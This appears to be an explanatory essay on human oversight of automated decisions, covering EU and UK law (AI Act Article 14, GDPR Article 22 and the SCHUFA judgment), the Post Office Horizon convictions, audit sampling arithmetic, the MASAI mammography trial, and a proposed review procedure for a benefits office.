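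A court must also know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants to an interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider counts anything below 80% as unfair, the system has failed the provider's standard, but the employer may still consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics, so it may not settle the question either. Without agreement on whether the shortlist was fair, nobody can tell whether an overseer who approved it relied too much on the system.

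Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. Article 14 gives the duty about automation bias to the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. But the deployer controls the clerk's workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how she uses the marks. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together to give deployers a similar duty.

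Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will just display a warning, which they argue isn't enough because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. The trial in Pakistan supports their concern, since training didn't fully protect the doctors from faulty advice. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias.

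A provider might also protect itself by encouraging overseers to doubt correct outputs. The office and its claimants would then be harmed when clerks overturned correct marks.

Article 14 may not apply to some systems on the high-risk list, because a provider can decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk. One possible ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily even on a system that is only meant to support them. A provider could therefore avoid the rule about automation bias by assuming that reviewers won't over-rely on the system.

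### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

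An organisation might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

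The court applied three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

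So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even if someone at the bank makes the final one. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

The court didn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's account of what banks did. How often people agree with a system doesn't by itself show how strongly they draw on it. Suppose a system is right on 99% of claims, and a clerk decides every claim correctly before she sees the system's mark. She agrees with the system 99% of the time without drawing on it. An office could learn more by hiding the marks on a random sample of claims and checking whether its clerks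 decide them differently.

The judgment doesn't depend on why people follow a score. A bank employee might weigh the score with everything else and nearly always find it decisive, or let it replace her own judgement. The bank would draw strongly on the score in both cases. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 even if the reviewer has real power to change it and everyone has complied with the AI Act.

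It is less clear how far this applies to a benefits office that runs its own system. Part of the court's reasoning concerned the gap that arises when one organisation produces the mark and another makes the decision, whereas the office does both. If Article 22 does apply, the office will probably need a law that authorises automated decisions. Its safeguards must at least let the claimant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and challenge the decision. These rights would give her little protection if the person who heard her challenge also deferred to the mark.

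The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed a position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing Article 22 remains law for now.

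### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

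The UK now allows most solely automated decisions that don't use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. If a clerk's involvement isn't meaningful, the decision counts as solely automated, so it may still be lawful, but the claimant gains these rights.

In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. European regulators adopted similar guidelines in 2018.

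This comes close to the total evidence view. A clerk who leaves the file closed because she trusts the mark doesn't consider the input data. If she reads the file but isn't allowed to act on what she finds, she lacks the authority to reject the mark. The UK test therefore seems to concern what the reviewer does, while the SCHUFA judgment concerns how much the outcome depends on the score. The two could give different results for the same clerk.

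| The clerk's practice | Article 22 after SCHUFA | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes every mark without reading the file** | Probably automated | Probably automated |
| **Reads every file and can override the mark, but almost always finds it decisive** | Possibly automated | Probably not automated |
| **Reads every file and often overrides the mark** | Probably not automated | Probably not automated |

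UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU.

### The presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, and courts went back to an older presumption that machines are in working order.

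As a result, a prosecutor can rely on a computer record without first proving that the computer was reliable. If the defendant produces evidence of a fault, the prosecutor must prove that the computer was working properly. The prosecutor must still prove the crime itself beyond reasonable doubt.

This doesn't quite give the court a preemptive reason, because a defendant can dispute both whether the computer worked properly and what its record seems to show, whereas the loser in Raz's arbitration can't reopen the argument about the fence. But if the defendant can't find evidence of a fault, the court may accept the record even though no one has tested the computer.

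The Post Office prosecutions show how hard it can be to find that evidence. Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with the Horizon accounting system, which sometimes showed money as missing from a branch when it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people who ran or worked in its branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. The people prosecuted could see the shortfalls on their screens, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled most of the information about Horizon's faults.

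In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. The court found that the Post Office had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions.

The presumption made the Post Office's withholding of evidence more damaging, because defendants who knew of no specific fault had little to challenge the record with. It didn't entitle the Post Office to withhold that evidence, and it doesn't explain every conviction. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, a defence expert raised possible problems with Horizon, and the jury still convicted her.

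Even a computer that is nearly always right may be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose 11,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set in 10,000. It will create about 13 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 20 shortfalls a year, about two in five shortfalls will be false. A presumption based on how computers usually perform is therefore weakest when someone relies on a record because it shows something unusual.

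In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed that April. Courts would waste a lot of time if they required proof that a computer was reliable before seeing any text message. Some lawyers and computer scientists have instead proposed that anyone relying on a computer's records should first disclose its known faults, error logs and audits. A defendant could then look for a reason to doubt the computer without discovering its faults herself.

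### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can make flawed government algorithms seem legitimate. Sterz and colleagues report that Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restricted solely automated decisions or emphasised human discretion. Green objects that people often can't provide the oversight these policies expect. For example, a benefits office could answer complaints about its marking system by saying that a clerk reviews every mark, then blame the clerk when a mark is wrong.

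Human checking can be useful even when an office adopted a system because it makes fewer mistakes than people do, though the arrangement is somewhat odd. A clerk less accurate than the system can still expose most of its errors if she judges independently. But an office can put a clerk in front of the screen without giving her a way to notice those errors or have them corrected.

Sterz and colleagues reply that oversight can work under the conditions they describe. They think Article 14 covers the overseer's knowledge, self-control and power to intervene fairly well, though it requires overseers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The article has no direct equivalent of their requirement that overseers have the right intentions, which matters if the office rewards the clerk for speed.

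A clerk who defers on principle may meet most of these conditions. She can override a mark, she is alert, and she wants as few wrong decisions as possible. But if she doesn't open the file, she usually won't know that a particular mark is wrong, so she can't correct it. She could still oversee the system effectively in other ways, such as by stopping it when it starts refusing every claim from one housing estate.

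The clerk's power to override can also be weaker than it looks. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. They also suggest that people may avoid overriding an output if they must file a report explaining why. If an office requires a report for each override but not for each accepted mark, the clerk has a reason to accept marks she doubts.

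Green's criticism and this reply are compatible, since Sterz and colleagues describe when oversight would work and Green doubts that it usually does. Green proposes that a government agency should have to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before it relies on them to do so. The agency would then have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes, rather than leaving a claimant to show that they had missed one.

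## How should a review procedure use an automated judgement?

Not everyone in an office has to check the system. A clerk may pass a mark without opening the file because a colleague is responsible for checking it. But suppose the clerk does this because a supervisor samples the marks, while the supervisor samples only a few because they assume the clerk reads every file. Each is then relying on a check that nobody makes, so the office has to decide who checks what and tell both of them.

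### Trusting people who don't fully trust the machine

Ferrario and Loi find an apparent paradox in arrangements like this. They argue that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some of the people who use AI not to trust AI fully.

Ferrario and Loi resolve the paradox by distinguishing what each person trusts. A doctor may trust a diagnostic system, but her patient trusts the doctor and the system working together, which they call an AI-user dyad. They treat trust as reliance with little monitoring, so a doctor who monitors the system closely trusts it less. But her monitoring may make the pair more reliable and so give her patient less reason to monitor them.

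In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a system about whether a patient has skin cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because, on average, it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. He then checks which parts of the image contributed most to its answer and finds that they are nowhere near the lesion. He keeps his own diagnosis, and the patient is better off because he checked.

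This shows that the public's trust and the dermatologist's caution are compatible. But the dermatologist still had to decide whether to look, and after a year of good results he would have grounds not to. Dividing the roles therefore moves the conflict between trust and checking to the checker. A supervisor who checks the clerk can face the same conflict.

An office can make the conflict easier for a checker than for a clerk left to decide for herself. It can make checking the checker's duty whether or not she doubts the system, and hide the system's mark until she has decided. It can also avoid giving her other work that conflicts with checking. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. He can't do both well if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less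 suitable.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, recommends designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democratic governments partly because elections, courts and limited terms of office all presuppose that officials might abuse their power. Laux derives six principles, intended mainly for public bodies:

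- **Justification.** The body should show that its overseers can do their job, preferably by testing them.
- **Periodical mandates.** Outside auditors should rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people should decide together, since one person may be biased or corrupt.
- **Limited competence of institutions.** No oversight body should have unchecked power, and such bodies should be able to check one another.
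- **Justiciability and accountability.** People whom a decision harms should be able to appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency.** The public should know how the oversight works, how well overseers did in tests, and whether a human is really involved.

None of this requires distrust. The clerk can believe all her colleagues are honest and still work under rules that would catch a dishonest one. Laux acknowledges, however, that the principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how the system fails. Laux also points out that two people are usually too few for pooling their judgements to improve accuracy, and would add a third if accuracy is the aim.

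### What each part of a procedure protects

Random audits help the office check whether it should rely on the system at all, but they don't help a claimant whose file was not in the sample.

**Blind checks** keep the checker's judgement independent, which it may not be if she sees the system's mark first. Sterz and colleagues note that people accept a system less when they have to think about a case before they decide, so clerks may dislike blind checks. The office can also easily reveal the mark by accident. If it sends the clerk only claims that the system has refused, she knows the mark as soon as she receives a file, so the office has to mix in some claims that the system has approved.

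**Planted errors** show whether a reviewer who does see the marks is reading the files. Suppose the office plants 50 wrong marks and she catches 30, or 60%. If she also finds 60 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 100, and she missed about 40. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The office must remove the planted errors before it pays or refuses anyone. Telling her which ones she missed also trains her. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's errors became better at recognising them.

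**Stated triggers** protect claimants whose cases the system handles badly. Lange's conditions for withholding deference are a starting point, but a trigger works best if someone can apply it without assessing the claim, as with "the claimant is self-employed" but not "the mark seems doubtful". Sterz and colleagues describe a technique in which the system produces the trigger by proposing a set of answers with at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, that answer stands, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. However, that probability is usually guaranteed only on average over all cases, so the set may often omit the right answer for some rare kind of claim.

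**Access to other evidence** protects claimants when the system had only part of the file. The reviewer needs a list of the documents the system processed, and time to call a claimant or an employer about anything missing.

**Authority to overrule** lets a claimant benefit from what a reviewer finds, but reviewers can misuse it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which judges departed from identical risk scores in racially patterned ways. The pattern showed up only when researchers later analysed many sentences together. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential decision should include a condition, testable by a third party, under which it would have gone the other way. A clerk might write: "Refused because the second job continues. Eligible if it ended before April." The claimant then knows which document to send. The office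 should ask for such notes on some accepted marks too, to avoid discouraging overrides.

**Escalation** lets the office use a clerk's disagreement with the system without letting her less accurate judgement decide the claim. Breast screening already works like this in some countries. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists in the German programme read each mammogram independently, after which a consensus conference or an arbitrator may be necessary. In the benefits office, the caseworker who settles a dispute should see both answers without knowing which is the system's.

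**Appeals** protect people when every other part of the procedure has failed them. They also reveal the office's mistakes, so the office should record why it originally refused each successful appellant.

### How many files should an audit open?

Suppose an auditor opens 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the system were wrong on 1% of all claims, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be:

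0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the error rate were 1% or higher, the chance of finding no errors in this audit would be less than 5%. The audit therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1%. For any large sample without errors, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so an office would need about 3,000 claims without an error to support a rate below 0.1%.

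One error among the 300 raises the upper limit on the true error rate to about 1.6%. Fifteen errors, the number we'd expect from a system that is right 95% of the time, would put the true error rate between roughly 3% and 8%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor is always right. A caseworker who misjudges 2% of claims will report about six errors in 300 even if the system marked every claim correctly, so someone should check those claims against another source, such as payroll records. If she notices only four in five of the system's errors, finding none in the sample supports an error rate below 1.25%, not 1%.

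A random sample also provides little information about rare kinds of claim. Suppose 100 of the year's 10,000 claims come from self-employed fishermen, and the system gets half of them wrong. A random sample of 300 will contain about three fishing claims. If the system makes no other mistakes, there is about a 22% chance that the sample will contain no errors at all. If the sample contains three fishing claims and the system judged all three correctly, the office can rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 63% for fishing claims.

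So the office has to sample fishing claims separately. It would need 59 sampled claims without an error to support an error rate below 5% on future fishing claims, which is more than half of a year's supply. To support a rate below 1%, it would need about 300, or three years' worth, and by then the developer may have replaced the system. For the rarest claims, an office may never be able to show that the system is reliable, so a person should decide them.

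### One radiologist or two?

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a procedure in which an AI system determined how much human checking each case received. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial took place at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI.

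In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas for them.

The main question was how many women would develop interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

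| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of all these cancers that screening found** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat the AI procedure as no worse than ordinary screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

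The evidence that screening with AI found more cancers is better. It found about 75 more than ordinary screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped. The European panel thinks it did, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

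Lund University also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If ordinary screening takes two readings per scan, that leaves about 1.1, so nearly nine scans in ten had a single reader. On those scans, the AI score replaced the second radiologist's judgement. But the system could not clear a woman or recall her for more tests, and at least one radiologist read every scan, even those with the lowest score. An office that wants to stop reading its low-risk claims therefore can't cite MASAI in support.

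The remaining radiologist saw the score, and she might have looked less carefully at a scan with a score of 2. We can't tell from the trial whether this happened, only that the whole procedure, including any such effect, worked about as well as the old one or better. Laux's principle of justification requires this kind of evidence. Ferrario and Loi thought it would be hard to get, because large sets of test data exist for AI systems but seldom for a doctor and a system working together.

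*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, which kept the radiologists' judgements independent. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI, as a third reader, could send a scan to a consensus conference even if neither of them had flagged it. This adds a judgement instead of replacing one, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings the radiologists do.

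The MASAI result also comes from one version of one system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of an approved AI model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Even an update that improves the model can change which scans get a second reader, so the hospital should audit the procedure again after an update.

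### When the work outgrows the reviewers

A review procedure that works at first may fail when the number of cases rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was pull requests, sets of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product.

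By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Because more developers were also submitting them, the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with: | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
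| **A human review with a written comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **An automated review** | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because the total number of pull requests tripled. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, perhaps because the reviews that disappeared had never caught much. He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects and hard-to-maintain code, so they conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. The company could find out more by having experienced engineers review a random sample of the changes that no human had read. It had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

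*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI, and similarly found less human review where there was more evidence of automation. Adding AI reviewers may not solve the problem, because checking their comments is itself a kind of reviewing. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers who responded to AI-generated review comments said they checked whether the comments were valid.

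He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity along with output, set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, decide in advance which changes may go through without a human, and keep track of the code that humans no longer read. The work of an audit need not grow with the number of claims, because a random sample of 300 supports the same limit on the error rate whether the office handles 10,000 claims or 100,000. Checking individual claims does take more work as their number grows, but only those checks correct particular decisions.

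### A procedure for the benefits office

Suppose the office again handles 10,000 claims a year, with the same accuracies as before (95% for the system, 85% for the clerk and 98% for the caseworker). It could proceed as follows:

1. **Before relying on the system,** auditors from another office decide 300 random claims without seeing the marks, and 60 claims from each of four rare types. They repeat this every year and after every update.
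2. **Claims that meet a trigger,** say 300 a year, go to the caseworker, who decides them without seeing the mark. The triggers include self-employment and any document that the system failed to process.
3. **All other claims marked ineligible,** say 2,000, go to the clerk with the mark hidden. The office mixes in 2,000 random claims marked eligible, and 60 test files whose answers it already knows.
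4. **When the clerk and the system disagree,** the caseworker sees both answers without labels. She can ask for more evidence and overrule either of them.
5. **The remaining 5,700 claims,** all marked eligible, are paid unread, if the law allows it.
6. **Anyone whom the office refuses** learns what would have changed the decision, and can appeal to someone who hasn't seen the mark.

If errors are independent and evenly spread, about 100 of the 2,000 refusals are wrong. The clerk disagrees with 85 of these, and the caseworker corrects about 83. The whole procedure takes about 5,600 readings, compared with 11,850 if the clerk reads every claim and the caseworker settles every dispute. Nobody has to decide whether she trusts a mark enough to leave the file closed.

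The procedure is weakest on the 5,700 claims that nobody reads, about 285 of which will be decided wrongly. Even a mistaken payment can harm the claimant. If the office discovers the mistake two years later and demands the money back, someone who has already spent it on rent may be worse off than if the office had refused her at the start.

When the clerk and the system make the same mistake, the office finds it only if the case is in the audit's sample. The triggers catch only the kinds of failure that somebody has anticipated, and they depend on an accurate record of what the system processed. Appeals depend on claimants having the time and confidence to bring them.

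The procedure is also easy to weaken without anyone noticing. If claims double, it needs about 10,700 readings a year. A manager with a long queue could show the clerk the marks, or drop the 2,000 eligible claims from her pile, and the office's figures for speed and agreement would improve. The office could guard against this by publishing how many blind readings it completes each month, and by setting in advance a minimum number below which it stops paying claims unread.
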